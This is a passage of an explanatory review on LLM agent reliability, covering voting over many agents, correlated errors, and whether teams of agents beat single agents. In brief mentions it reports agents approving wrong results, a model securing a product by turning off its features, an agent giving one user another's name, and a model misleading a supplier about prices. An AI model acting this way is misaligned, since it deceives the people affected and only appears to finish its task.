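If a single error ruins the task, an agent that gets 99% of its steps right has almost no chance of completing a thousand of them. A developer can look for a better model, or keep the same one and run each step several times. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) reports using repetition to complete 1,048,575 steps without a mistake. The model was gpt-4.1-mini, a small model that doesn't reason before it answers.

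### One move per agent

The Towers of Hanoi puzzle has three pegs, with a stack of disks of different sizes on the first. The player must move the stack to the third peg, one disk at a time, and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. Before moving the largest disk, the player has to move all the others out of the way, then move them back on top of it afterwards. Each extra disk therefore doubles the number of moves and adds one, so *D* disks take 2<sup>*D*</sup> − 1 moves, or 1,048,575 for 20 disks.

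Models that had to write out the whole list of moves in one reply usually managed five or six disks, but with more disks their success rate fell to zero. *A model of errors in transformers* (2026) found that a build-up of small random errors fits this drop better than a failure of reasoning does.

Meyerson and colleagues gave each move to a separate agent, which in their system is a single call to the model. The prompt contains the previous move, the current position of the disks and a complete strategy. If the previous move did not involve the smallest disk, the agent should move that disk one peg clockwise. Otherwise, it should make the only legal move that does not involve the smallest disk. The agent replies with its move and the new position, which the program passes to the next agent.

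No agent sees the history, so seeing earlier mistakes can't make new ones more likely, as it did in the running sums that Sinha and colleagues tested. But a wrong position would still ruin every move after it, so the program has to catch errors before passing the position on.

### Voting until one answer leads by *k*

For each move, the program collects answers from several agents and stops when one answer has *k* more votes than any other. Suppose that each vote is right with probability *p* and that all the wrong votes go to the same answer, which is the worst case.

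Take any sequence of votes that ends with the right answer *k* ahead. If we swap every right vote for a wrong one and every wrong vote for a right one, we get a sequence that ends with the wrong answer *k* ahead. The original has *k* more right votes than wrong ones, so it is (*p*/(1 − *p*))<sup>*k*</sup> times as likely as its mirror image. This holds for every such sequence, so the right answer wins (*p*/(1 − *p*))<sup>*k*</sup> times as often as the wrong one, and

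P(step is right) = 1 / (1 + ((1 − *p*)/*p*)<sup>*k*</sup>)

The chance that the whole run succeeds is this number raised to the power of 1,048,575. The table shows the results for *p* = 0.99.

| *k* | Chance that a step goes wrong | Chance that the whole run succeeds | Average votes per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 | practically 0 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 1 in 9,802 | practically 0 | 2.0 |
| 3 | 1 in 970,300 | 34% | 3.1 |
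| 4 | 1 in 96 million | 99% | 4.1 |

Raising *k* from 3 to 4 takes about a third more calls and turns probable failure into near-certain success. The required *k* grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps. For a 90% chance of success at *p* = 0.99, a thousand steps need a *k* of 2, a million need 4 and a billion need 5. The total number of calls for *s* steps therefore grows in proportion to *s* ln *s*, only slightly faster than the number of steps.

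The cost stays this low only if each agent makes a single move. If each agent made *m* moves, its vote would be correct only if all *m* were right, and the expected number of calls per correct vote would grow by a factor of 1/*p*<sup>*m*−1</sup>. At *p* = 0.99, that factor is 2.7 for 100 moves and about 23,000 for 1,000.

### The run

To choose a model, Meyerson and colleagues estimated error rates and costs from a sample of steps. Some reasoning models made fewer errors than gpt-4.1-mini but cost so much more per call that using them would have added thousands of dollars. Based on the estimates, gpt-4.1-mini needed a *k* of 3 for a 95% chance of success. By the formula, a *k* of 3 is enough if fewer than about 0.36% of votes are wrong, and the model's error rate on replies of normal length was around 0.1%. Each move needed at least three votes, so the run took more than 3.1 million calls.

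The program counted a reply as a vote only if it stayed within 750 tokens and followed the required format, which included listing each of the 20 disks exactly once in any position it gave. Long replies were a bad sign because the model tended to go in circles after an early mistake. In one reply, it treated the second-smallest disk as free to move although the smallest was on top of it. It then found three legal moves instead of the one expected under the strategy, and rechecked them until it reached the length limit.

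About 10% of answers longer than 700 tokens were wrong. Such answers were too rare to change the average much, but they tended to cluster on the same steps. If errors had been independent, the first two votes would both have been wrong on at most one or two steps in the whole run. Both were wrong much more often when a more lenient program repaired badly formatted answers instead of discarding them.

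One step needed 18 votes. The position listed each peg's disks from the bottom up, and several agents mistook disk 14, at the bottom of the third peg, for the top disk, so they moved disk 13 onto that peg. Some wrote disk 13 at the start of the list and others at the end, so the program counted two different wrong answers, and the right answer eventually pulled ahead. The vote might have been closer if these agents had all written the same wrong answer.

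A preliminary test had not revealed such a step. In two runs over the same 10,000 randomly chosen steps, the model never got the same step wrong twice. But a sample of that size has only about a 1% chance of including any particular step out of a million.

### When the wrong answer wins

In *LEAD*, Pushkin and Abbé (2026) tried the same splitting and voting on a puzzle called Checkers Jumping, but without the rules for discarding suspicious replies. A row of cells holds red checkers on the left and the same number of blue ones on the right, with one empty cell between them. The player has to swap the two colours by sliding and jumping the checkers forwards. As in the Hanoi experiment, the prompt contained a full strategy. The table shows how often the model o4-mini solved the whole puzzle.

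| Method | 11 per colour (143 moves) | 12 (168 moves) | 13 (195 moves) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One call per move | 14% | 0% | 0% |
| Voting with *k* = 3 | 76% | 16% | 0% |
| Voting with lookahead | 100% | 56% | 76% |

A system that can handle a million moves in one puzzle failed at another that takes fewer than 200. On most moves o4-mini was almost never wrong, but on a few it was wrong more than half the time. When it was wrong, it had usually chosen the right move but left out one red checker when copying a long row of them.

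When most votes share the same mistake, a larger *k* makes the wrong result more likely. Suppose 60% of votes go to the board with the missing checker and 40% to the correct board, so the ratio (1 − *p*)/*p* is 1.5. The correct board then wins 23% of the time with a *k* of 3, and less than 2% of the time with a *k* of 10.

Other changes to the architecture can still help. A program that counted the checkers would reject the shorter board, much as the Hanoi program rejected positions with a missing disk. Pushkin and Abbé instead used lookahead. When the votes on a move disagree, their program prompts the model for the next eight moves from both the current position and the one before it. It then counts the votes for the disputed move across these longer answers. Starting from a different position can change the model's errors. On the hardest move with 15 checkers per colour, GPT-5.2 was right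 half the time when it started at that move and every time when it started two moves earlier. For o4-mini with 13 per colour, lookahead used about 7.0 million tokens per run, compared with 1.5 million for plain voting.

Using several models might also help, since the models Pushkin and Abbé tested mostly struggled with different moves. But models often share mistakes on questions of fact. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that got a multiple-choice question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%. If errors were independent, a majority vote of 15 models that were each right 80% of the time would be right on more than 99% of questions. Better models may not solve this problem, because *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors were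 more strongly correlated among more accurate models and among models from the same developer.

*Odds Law* (2026) gives a formula for how much correlation reduces the value of extra votes. If the correlation between voters is γ, then *n* voters are worth about *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)γ) independent ones. At a correlation of 0.1, a thousand voters are worth about ten independent ones. The paper also proves that the error rate of a majority vote can't fall below the share of cases in which a common cause makes most voters wrong.

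*LLMs as a Jury* (2026) measured a limit of this kind on 198 science questions. Every model on a panel gave the same wrong answer to four of them, about 2%, so no rule based on agreement could have flagged these answers. On a question about the enthalpy of formation (the heat released or absorbed when a compound forms), for example, the models all followed the convention of giving the value per mole.

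### Invoices and software

The Hanoi run had a known procedure, steps that could be fully described in a short prompt, nearly independent errors, and answers that a program could compare exactly. A task with these features often doesn't need a language model. A few lines of ordinary code solve the Towers of Hanoi, as Meyerson and colleagues acknowledge. Their method would be more useful where the procedure is fixed but each step involves reading everyday language.

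*The Six Sigma Agent* (Patel, Surendira and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the company Lyzr, applies splitting and voting to invoices, support tickets and contracts. The system collects five answers to each step from different models, and up to 13 if the vote is close. The paper reports 3.4 errors per million actions, compared with 50,000 for a single cheap model.

Their own formula for correlated errors supports a much weaker claim. It gives an upper limit on the error rate of (1 − ρ)*P* + ρ*p*, where *P* is the error rate of the vote if errors are independent and ρ is the correlation between models. With their figures of 0.08 for ρ and 5% for *p*, the limit is about 4,000 errors per million. The true rate could be lower, but the formula doesn't guarantee anything close to 3.4 per million. Patel and colleagues say the method can tolerate a correlation of about 0.99, but solving the inequality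 correctly gives a maximum of about 0.00005 for 13 agents. They do accept that voting can't correct a bias that all the agents share.

Comparing the answers is also harder than in a puzzle. Their program groups answers by similarity of meaning, so "$5M" and "$5,000,000" count as the same vote. Two invoice totals that differ by one digit may look just as similar, and the program could then count a wrong total as a vote for the right one.

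Two programs can look different and do the same thing. In *Semantic Voting*, Jiang, Yi and Zhu (2026) had Gemini models write 50 versions of each of several hundred short Python functions, and compared ways of choosing one version. A strict vote ran every version on a set of test inputs, discarded any that crashed even once, and picked the most common set of outputs. It chose a correct program 39% to 77% of the time, depending on the model and benchmark. Taking the first version with valid syntax gave a correct program 91% to 97% of the time.

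Discarding suspicious answers had helped with the disks, but here it removed good programs, because some test inputs were ones the function was never meant to handle. A more lenient vote, which compared how the programs behaved, including crashes, scored 19 to 52 percentage points higher than the strict one. But the best lenient method beat taking the first valid version by at most 2.4 points, and was sometimes slightly worse. When a lenient vote passed over a correct program, it often did so on the same problems with different models or settings, which suggests shared mistakes.

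Other tests of coding agents found similar errors. In *EvoMAS* (2026), five of six agents misplaced the same parentheses when translating a logical expression into Python, and all five got the same wrong answer. *X-Coder* (2026) selected reference solutions by voting among eight candidate programs, and 7.85% of the selected solutions were wrong.

These experiments voted on short programs or expressions. Repairing a large piece of software would also require someone to divide the work into steps and state what each should achieve. *SWE-Proof* (2026) found that agents made much better repairs when they had a correct formal specification, an exact description of what the code must do. They gained nothing from writing their own specifications, because they left out part of the behaviour that the repair required.

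Dividing a task can also hide information from the agents that need it. Meyerson and colleagues suggest that narrow agents are safer, because developers can limit what each one sees and does and audit it more easily. But *Governance at the Boundary* (2026), which tested agents on checks for money laundering, found that splitting the task made them worse at following the rules because facts got lost between agents. The loss was 56% to 85% with a 32-billion-parameter model, but only 3% to 6% with gpt-4.1-mini. The Hanoi agents avoided this problem because they needed to know only the position of 20 disks and the previous move.

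### Choosing the plan

Splitting and voting can remove slips in execution as long as the right answer remains the most common one. The Hanoi run did not test whether the agents could find a good plan, because the researchers had deliberately put one in the prompt. (Models often suggest this same strategy when asked, so the agents might have managed without help on this puzzle.)

In a smaller experiment, Meyerson and colleagues had agents divide the work themselves. Some agents proposed ways to split a multiplication into two simpler problems, and others voted on the proposals. With enough votes, the system correctly multiplied every pair of five-digit numbers it was given and about 95% of the pairs of six-digit numbers. This shows that agents can vote on a plan as well as on a step, but multiplication has one right answer and well-known ways to divide the work.

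Voting is less reliable for choosing plans for a business or a large software project. Several agents might all prefer the same bad idea, and counting their votes doesn't show whether the most popular plan is a good one. Willison describes GPT-6 Astra securing a product by turning off its features, which may be a mistake of this kind. If most copies of the model would have made the same choice, a system that voted on every step would have carried out the wrong plan without an error.

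## Coordination: when a team of agents does worse than one

In the million-step run, each agent had to pass on only its move and the position of 20 disks. Agents that write a program or a market report together must share far more information, and the 2025 review predicted problems at these handovers. To measure how much harm the handovers do, we need to compare teams with a single agent on the same tasks, because an agent working alone might have failed too.

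### Fourteen kinds of failure

In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) studied 1,642 runs from seven frameworks for building teams of agents. The tasks covered programming, mathematics and general assistance.

Six experts drew up the failure categories by reading about 150 runs, which averaged more than 15,000 lines of text each, without starting from a fixed list of failures. Three annotators then independently labelled the same small batches of runs, compared their answers and sharpened the definitions. Their agreement reached 0.88 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

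Labelling every run by hand would have taken too long, so the researchers gave OpenAI's o1 model the definitions and some worked examples and had it label the runs. Its agreement with the experts was lower, at 0.77. It found 77% of the failures the experts had marked, and 83% of the failures it reported were ones they had also marked. The shares in the table are therefore approximate. They are percentages of all labels, and one run can have several labels.

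| Group | Kind of failure | Share (%) |
|---|---|---|
| System design (44.2%) | Repeating a finished step | 15.7 |
| | Not recognising when to stop | 12.4 |
| | Breaking the task's instructions | 11.8 |
| | Losing earlier parts of the conversation | 2.8 |
| | Stepping outside an assigned role | 1.5 |
| Misalignment between agents (32.3%) | Acting against its own stated reasoning | 13.2 |
| | Drifting off the task | 7.4 |
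| | Not asking for clarification | 6.8 |
| | Restarting the conversation for no reason | 2.2 |
| | Ignoring another agent's input | 1.9 |
| | Withholding information | 0.8 |
| Verification (23.5%) | Approving a wrong result | 9.1 |
| | Checking too little or not at all | 8.2 |
| | Ending the task too early | 6.2 |

Only two of the failures, withholding information and ignoring another agent's input, clearly require a second agent, and together they make up less than 3% of the labels. An agent working alone can also repeat a step, stop too early or approve its own wrong answer.

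The names of the groups can also mislead, because they describe what happened in a run, not why. Repeating a finished step counts as a flaw in system design, yet a better model might have noticed that the step was finished. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov (2026), in *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, nevertheless cite the study as evidence that 79% of failures come from specification and coordination rather than from the limits of the model. They also write that such systems fail "in production" between 41% and 87% of the time, although the runs came from test tasks.

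The teams that Cemri and colleagues studied shared an orchestrator and a workspace. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) examines agents that act for different people and keep their information private. Three of the 14 failures, including repeated steps, don't arise among these agents because they have no common process, but new failures appear. For example, an agent may never discover that another agent has the ability it needs, or may find that agent only if the request uses the right words.

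### A login that never worked

Withholding information is rare, but it shows how two agents can fail when either could have prevented the failure. In one run, a supervisor agent needed information from a phone app that a second agent operated. The app's instructions required a phone number as the username. The phone agent had access to this rule but didn't pass it on when the supervisor supplied a username in the wrong format. The supervisor never asked why the login had failed, and the task failed after several more attempts.

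A single agent would have had the rule and the failed login in the same prompt. It might still have overlooked the rule, but it would not have needed another agent to mention it. In the team, the rule was in the system throughout, but not in the prompt of the agent that needed it.

Agents that check work can fail in a similar way if nobody gives them the right test. One team of agents in the ChatDev framework had to write a chess program that accepted moves in standard notation, such as "Qd4", but its program expected pairs of coordinates. Agents in ChatDev tended to check whether code would compile, which doesn't show whether a program follows the rules of chess or does what the user asked.

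### What better prompts and a new structure gained

Cemri and colleagues tried to repair two frameworks, ChatDev and AG2, without changing the model. ChatDev imitates a software company, with agents in roles such as chief executive, programmer and reviewer. They first rewrote the role instructions. Separately, they let the work loop back until the agent acting as chief technology officer confirmed that the team had dealt with all the review comments. For AG2, which they tested on mathematics problems, they added a verification section to the prompt, and in another version split the work among a solver, a coder and a verifier.

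| System and test | Original (%) | Better prompts (%) | New structure (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatDev, small programs | 25.0 | 34.4 | 40.6 |
| ChatDev, short functions | 89.6 | 90.3 | 91.5 |
| AG2 with GPT-4, mathematics | 84.75 | 89.75 | 85.50 |
| AG2 with GPT-4o, mathematics | 84.25 | 89.00 | 88.83 |

The percentages are consistent with a test of 32 programs. If that was the test size, the largest gain was only five programs, between the original ChatDev and its best version. For AG2, adding a few lines to the prompt worked at least as well as adding a third agent.

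Cemri and colleagues conclude that stronger models alone will not be enough. They compare agent teams to human organisations, where capable people can still fail together if the organisation is badly designed. Their experiments partly support this argument, since the same model did better in a better design. But the experiments don't show whether a stronger model would have done well enough in the old design.

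Later work partly supports the claim. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) applies the same 14 categories to newer models that investigate faults in computer systems. Gemini 3 Flash approved a wrong result in 66% of failed runs and 14% of successful ones. Kimi K2 did so in 83% and 43%, and GPT-OSS-120B in 94% and 50%. So bad checking did not disappear with newer models, but we can't tell whether it has become less common because the tasks were different from those of Cemri and colleagues.

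### One agent or several, with the same tools

A direct comparison needs the same model, tools and tasks with different arrangements of agents. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, tested nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic in five arrangements on six benchmarks, though one of the models was no longer available for two of them. The teams normally had three working agents:

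- In an independent team, the agents work separately, and the program joins their answers together without comparing them.
- In a centralised team, an orchestrator assigns the work, checks the results and combines them.
- In a decentralised team, the agents exchange arguments over several rounds and settle on an answer.
- A hybrid team has an orchestrator and also lets its agents talk to each other.

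The fifth arrangement is a single agent. The table gives average success rates in percent for three of the five.

| Task | One agent | Independent team | Centralised team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 35 | 55 | 63 |
| Web research | 32 | 21 | 32 |
| Office tasks | 63 | 56 | 62 |
| Software repair | 52 | 44 | 51 |
| Work at a command line | 34 | 35 | 28 |
| Crafting in *Minecraft* | 57 | 17 | 28 |

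The decentralised team did slightly better than one agent on web research (35%) and office tasks (66%). Across all the benchmarks and teams, using several agents lowered performance by an average of 0.3%, but this average includes a gain of 81% in finance and a loss of 70% in *Minecraft*. Software repair and command-line work had only 20 tasks each, so a model's success rate in any one arrangement could be off by about 20 percentage points, and small differences there mean little.

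The runs suggest why finance and crafting came out so differently. A question about a merger might require recent news, official filings and an assessment of how the companies operate. A single agent searched through these one at a time and tended not to get far into any of them. In the centralised team, each agent took one topic, and the orchestrator combined their three fairly short reports.

To craft a wall of diorite (a kind of stone), an agent has to look up the recipe, move six blocks into the right pattern and craft the wall. A single agent took three turns. The centralised team assigned looking up the recipe to one agent, the inventory to a second and the crafting to a third. Looking up a recipe is instantaneous and every agent could already see the inventory, so the first two agents only added messages. Every team did worse than a single agent on these tasks. The best of them, the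 hybrid team, scored 35%.

Kim and colleagues intended all the arrangements to have the same budget, an average of 4,800 tokens per attempt, but other figures in their paper seem inconsistent with that. The single agent could take at most 10 turns, while three subagents, each taking three turns in each of five rounds, could take 45. The centralised team also had almost the same overall success rate as the single agent but less than a third as many successes per thousand tokens, which would be impossible if both had used the same number of tokens. Extra tokens may therefore explain part of the gain in finance. They can't explain the losses in crafting, which look worse if the teams had more tokens.

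### An hour's work for four agents

Suppose a task takes one agent 60 minutes, and *s* of those minutes have to happen in sequence. The remaining work divides evenly among *n* agents. In each round of discussion, every agent has one exchange with every other agent, and an exchange takes up two minutes of both agents' time. With *r* rounds, the team finishes after

*T* = *s* + (60 − *s*)/*n* + 2*r*(*n* − 1)

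minutes. For four agents, each round costs everyone six minutes.

| Arrangement | Everything divides (*s* = 0) | 40 minutes in sequence (*s* = 40) | Total working time |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent | 60 minutes | 60 minutes | 60 minutes |
| Four agents, no discussion | 15 | 45 | 60 |
| Four agents, one round | 21 | 51 | 84 |
| Four agents, three rounds | 33 | 63 | 132 |

If the whole task can be divided, the team finishes much sooner than a single agent, even with three rounds of discussion, though it does more than twice as much work in total. If 40 minutes of the work must be done in sequence, the team finishes later than the single agent. If the agents' combined working time is limited to 60 minutes, three rounds of discussion would take 72 and leave no time for the task.

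Adding agents eventually makes even divisible work slower. With one round of exchanges, a team of five or six agents is fastest, finishing in 20 minutes, while ten agents need 24. With three rounds, the best size is three. An orchestrator can save some of this time by reducing the number of exchanges. Four agents who all talk to each other have six exchanges per round, but if one is the orchestrator and the other three talk only to it, they have three. This saves time only while the orchestrator can keep up with the messages.

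Real teams show a similar pattern. In the experiments by Kim and colleagues, the single agent took an average of 7.2 turns, the centralised team 27.7 and the hybrid team 44.3. They fitted this formula to the averages:

turns = 2.72 × (*n* + 0.5)<sup>1.724</sup>

The formula predicts about 69 turns for six agents and 157 for ten. Most of the data come from much smaller teams, so its predictions for large teams are uncertain. The researchers also tested teams of up to nine agents with two models. Gemini 2.0 Flash did best with seven agents, while the gains for the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro levelled off at a smaller team size.

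*When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) reports that teams building applications used the fewest tokens per agent when they had about eight agents. Total token use kept rising as teams grew, but it rose more slowly than the number of agents until teams reached about eight.

### Lost facts and shared resources

The formula assumes that every exchange works. In practice, an agent has to summarize what it knows in a message, which may leave out something important. Suppose an orchestrator has a 98% chance of passing on each necessary fact, and the subagents need 20 facts between them. They would receive all 20 in only 67% of runs. A single agent would have all 20 in its prompt, unless the prompt had grown so long that the program had to shorten it.

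Splitting the context doesn't always lose information, though. Kim and colleagues found that answers failed to account for something established earlier in roughly 16% to 25% of cases for the single agent and 24.1% for the independent team, but only 8.3% for the centralised team. An orchestrator can lose facts when it hands out the work, but it may recover others when it compares the reports and notices that one has left something out.

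Agents can also get in each other's way when they share an environment. Two agents might each plan to use the same six blocks in *Minecraft*, or to edit the same function in a program. Each plan is sensible on its own, and the conflict appears only when both agents act. Kim and colleagues counted such conflicts as coordination failures, along with misread messages and differing beliefs about the current situation. These failures occurred in 1.8% of cases in centralised teams, 3.2% in decentralised teams and 12.4% in hybrid teams. Independent teams had none because their agents never coordinated, but they got the worst results overall.

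A developer can prevent some conflicts with ordinary software methods, such as locking a file while one agent edits it or giving each agent its own copy. Locks make the other agents wait, and separate copies postpone the conflict until someone merges them. Neither method helps when two agents work from different assumptions about what the finished program should do.

### What "17 times the errors" means

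The best-known result from Kim and colleagues is that independent teams amplify errors 17.2 times, compared with 7.8 times for decentralised teams, 5.1 for hybrid teams and 4.4 for centralised ones. The 17.2 figure can't mean that an independent team gives 17 times as many wrong answers as one agent. The single agent failed on 53.4% of tasks on average, so even a team that failed every time would have less than twice as many failures.

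The ratio of failure rates is a simpler measure:

amplification = (1 − *P*<sub>team</sub>) / (1 − *P*<sub>single</sub>)

Here *P* is the success rate. The independent team succeeded 37.0% of the time and the single agent 46.6%, so the ratio of their failure rates is 0.630/0.534, or 1.18. For the centralised team, the ratio is 1.01. Kim and colleagues give a range of about 1.1 to 1.3 for this measure.

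The larger numbers come from an analysis of the tokens in each run and are meant to measure the extra work that results when agents fail to coordinate. They are harder to interpret, particularly for independent teams, whose agents don't coordinate at all. Amplification measured this way also did not significantly predict team performance once the researchers controlled for other features, such as the number of extra turns.

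There is better evidence that checking matters. In the three arrangements where agents checked each other's work or an orchestrator checked it, the rate of factual errors was 22.7% lower than for a single agent. The reduction was greatest in finance, at 31.4%, probably because numbers are easier to check than web research. In teams whose agents worked independently, errors rose by 4.6%.

The independent team is a weak baseline, however, because its program only joins the agents' answers together. Meyerson and colleagues also had agents work without talking to each other, but their program compared the answers and took a vote. An independent team that voted might do much better on tasks whose answers a program can compare.

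### Does a 45% success rate make a team pointless?

Kim and colleagues recommend against using a team when a single agent already succeeds on more than about 45% of tasks. A threshold like this is plausible because an agent that fails on most tasks leaves plenty of room for improvement, while coordination adds much the same overhead however good the agents are.

The exact threshold rests on weaker evidence. It comes from a statistical model of all 260 combinations of model, benchmark and arrangement, in which the benefit of more agents is proportional to

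0.040 − 0.236 × *P*

where *P* is the single agent's success rate, measured in standard deviations above or below the average. The benefit disappears when *P* is 0.17, which corresponds to a success rate of about 45%. But the 95% confidence interval for the first number runs from −0.074 to 0.155. The true threshold could therefore be well above or below 45%.

Combinations that share a benchmark resemble each other, so they provide less evidence than 260 separate experiments would. When the researchers allowed for this, the second number was no longer statistically significant (*p* = 0.105). They still call the threshold their most robust finding and cite a *p*-value of 0.004. In their table of corrected results, that value belongs to another part of the model, which reflects the unsurprising fact that success rates tend to be higher on tasks that a single agent does well.

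More direct evidence comes from software repair and command-line work, where the rule held for 15 of 16 combinations of model and benchmark. Some averages also go against the rule. Decentralised teams did slightly better than one agent on office tasks, where one agent already succeeded 63% of the time. On command-line work, one agent succeeded only 34% of the time, but centralised teams did worse.

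Three newer models tested on web research fit the general pattern. Gemini 3.0 Flash rose from 34% alone to 48% in its best team, and Gemini 3.0 Pro from 36% to 50%. GPT-5.2 rose from 45% to 48%, a difference that could be due to chance. These comparisons somewhat favor the teams, because they compare the best of four teams with a single agent. The statistical model had predicted that a hybrid team would do best for all three models, but it didn't do best for any of them.

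So the threshold is more useful as a warning than as a rule. A developer whose agent already succeeds on most tasks should expect less benefit from a team, but how the work divides matters more than the agent's success rate. Finance and *Minecraft* tasks scored almost the same on the researchers' scale of task complexity, yet teams helped on one and hurt on the other.

Better models will not necessarily make teams useless. Models with higher scores on general tests did better in all the arrangements, and developers will keep giving them harder tasks on which a single agent often fails. But a team that was worth its cost last year may no longer be worth it if a single agent with a stronger model can now do the task alone.

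### How a discussion settles on the wrong answer

Decentralised teams rely on agents to correct each other, which works only if they give up wrong answers more readily than right ones. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Pitre, Hou and colleagues, 2026) examined 3,211 failed discussions among agents on questions from medicine, finance, ethics, programming and other fields. The agents answered, read each other's answers and revised their own over several rounds. A language model sorted the failures into categories, and its labels agreed well with those of human annotators on a sample of 200.

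The researchers also labelled 500 successful discussions, without telling the labelling model how they had ended. The table shows the percentage of discussions with each kind of error.

| Kind of error | Successful discussions | Failed discussions |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | 35 | 35 |
| Use of tools or evidence | 39 | 38 |
| Coordination | 14 | 53 |
| Agreeing too early | 20 | 71 |
| Keeping a wrong view of the question | 8 | 60 |
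| Failing to recover from a mistake (all kinds) | 37 | 94 |

Successful teams made as many reasoning errors as failed ones. Pitre and colleagues conclude that successful teams differed in recovering from their errors. That is partly true by definition, since a team that gives a wrong final answer has almost always failed to correct something. Early agreement was much more common in failed discussions, which is a more informative result. Many problems began in the second round, when the agents first saw each other's answers.

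After a team agreed too early, its agents were 1.6 times as likely to ignore a later correction as agents in comparable discussions at the same stage. A hard question could cause both the early agreement and the ignored correction, so this doesn't prove that one led to the other. The pattern resembles the self-conditioning that Sinha and colleagues found in single models, but here the wrong answers in the prompt come from several agents and look like independent support.

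An agent that starts with the right answer but is in the minority often fails to change the team's outcome. This happened to at least one agent in 13.5% of discussions, while such an agent succeeded in 5.8%. Stated confidence is a poor guide to which agent the team should believe, because agents became more confident as the discussion went on even when they were wrong.

Still, discussion did more good than harm overall. A wrong initial majority became right in 20.7% of discussions, and a right one became wrong in 3.6%, so the share of teams with a correct majority rose from about 39% to 56%. Much of this gain came from medical questions. Discussion made teams less accurate on ethical questions, where 3.3% of majorities changed from wrong to right and 12.3% from right to wrong. Agents can settle a medical dispute by pointing to evidence, but on an ethical question they may have only each other's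 opinions to consult.

Increasing the team from three agents to seven did not significantly reduce failures, and neither did assigning roles or adding a hierarchy. Giving the agents a document search tool cut the failure rate from 74.6% to 36.4% on questions that required several pieces of information. A single agent can use the same tool, so a developer should probably try one agent with search before adding more.

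These teams were made up of models that anyone can download, some of them small, and they discussed questions rather than building something. Teams that work on shared files may fail differently. Some group behaviour goes beyond failed discussion, and it can be hard to tell which agent caused a failure, but these are separate problems.

### When one agent is the better choice

Anthropic's research system did far better than a single agent on the company's internal test, which is good evidence that teams of agents can work. The gains in finance also support this. Supporters of teams can reasonably object to average results like the −0.3% above, because the average includes tasks that don't require a team, such as crafting walls in *Minecraft*.

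But Anthropic attributed most of its gain to the extra tokens, and a team often reads more documents than a single agent. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov draw on Ao and colleagues' argument that most published comparisons can't separate the effect of how the agents were arranged from the effect of the information they had. They also cite work by Xu and colleagues in which single agents with the same tools and documents often matched teams or beat them at a much lower cost.

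In their own experiment, Nechepurenko and Shuvalov used Claude Opus 4.6 to predict the outcomes of 100 questions from Polymarket, a site where people bet on future events. They kept the model, prompt template and tools the same across five arrangements and turned off web search so that no arrangement could find more information than another. After correcting for the number of comparisons, they found no significant difference between any two arrangements. With only 100 questions, they could easily have missed a modest advantage. But with web search off, they saw no differences as large as those in finance.

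A team of agents may beat a single agent because the agents work well together or because they use more computation. The difference may not matter to someone who only wants the task done, but it matters if a single agent would do better with the same computation. A developer can test this by giving one agent the team's tools and documents and as many tokens as the whole team used, perhaps for a second attempt or a longer search. If the team's advantage disappears, the extra agents helped only by using more computation.

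A single agent is the safer starting point when each step depends on the last, when most steps need the same background, or when one agent already succeeds most of the time. Repairing a fault that runs through a whole program often fits this description, because an agent changing one part needs to know what happened in the others. A team makes more sense when the parts of the task are separate and each result is short enough to pass on without losing much. The team also needs a way to check results that doesn't depend on the agents agreeing with each other.

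Many tasks contain both kinds of work. For the two-day meeting of sixty people, one agent could keep track of the budget, dates and allergies, and start helpers only for the separate searches. The helpers wouldn't need to communicate with each other.

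## Emergent behaviour: what groups of agents do that single agents do not

A behaviour is emergent if a group of agents shows it but no member shows it when tested alone. Many failures of agent teams are not emergent in this sense, because they also happen to agents working alone.

### Applying the test

Writers often call surprising behaviour emergent even when a single agent can produce it. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (Miehling, Natesan Ramamurthy and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an agent in a simulated workplace that couldn't find the user it was looking for, so it gave another user that name. That took only one agent. A single agent can also mislead a supplier about the prices it has paid, as Claude Opus 5.5 did. A deadlock is emergent because it takes two agents to wait for each other. The endless loops that the 2025 review also lists are not emergent, since single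 agents got into them while running vending machines.

A lone agent can't reach an agreement or crash a market, so we learn little from observing that groups do these things and single agents do not. It is more informative to compare what a group does with what we would expect from its members' separate choices.

The result also depends on what the tester puts in the prompt. In a group, an agent's prompt fills with the other agents' messages, and the agent may respond to them in ways that a test with an empty history would not reveal.

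### Agreeing on a name without a leader

Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (2024, published in *Science Advances* in 2025), studied groups of agents playing the naming game, which researchers had already used with human volunteers. The main version has 24 agents, all running on the same model. A program repeatedly picks two at random, and each chooses one of ten letters without seeing the other's choice. Each agent gains 100 points if the letters match and loses 50 if they don't.

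Each agent's prompt contains the results of its own last five meetings. It doesn't mention the group, and nothing rewards the agents for agreeing as a group. The program also shuffles the list of letters every time, so the agents can't coordinate by picking the first one.

Suppose agent 1 picks F and agent 2 picks J. Both lose 50 points. After a failure like this, an agent usually switches to its partner's letter, so agent 1 picks J in its next meeting. If its new partner also picks J, both gain 100 points and will probably pick J again.

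If agents remembered only their last meeting, two that disagreed would swap letters, and J would be no more common than before. With a longer memory, an agent that has had a run of matches on J may keep it after one failure while its partner switches to J, so J gains a user. A letter that becomes slightly more common by chance then produces more matches. Matches on J make up about 1% of meetings when 10% of agents use it and about 25% when 50% do.

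Every group settled on a single letter. Groups of Llama 3, Llama 3.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet agents did so within 15 rounds, where each round had as many meetings as there were agents in the group. Llama 2 groups took longer. Groups of up to 200 Llama 3 agents also agreed, as did groups that could choose from all 26 letters.

### A preference that no agent starts with

When agents could choose any letter of the alphabet, the groups settled on A. That preference isn't emergent, because a lone agent with no history also picks A far more often than any other letter. To look for a preference that arises only in groups, Flint Ashery and colleagues limited the choice to Q and M. They measured the first choices of agents with no history thousands of times, then ran each group 40 times.

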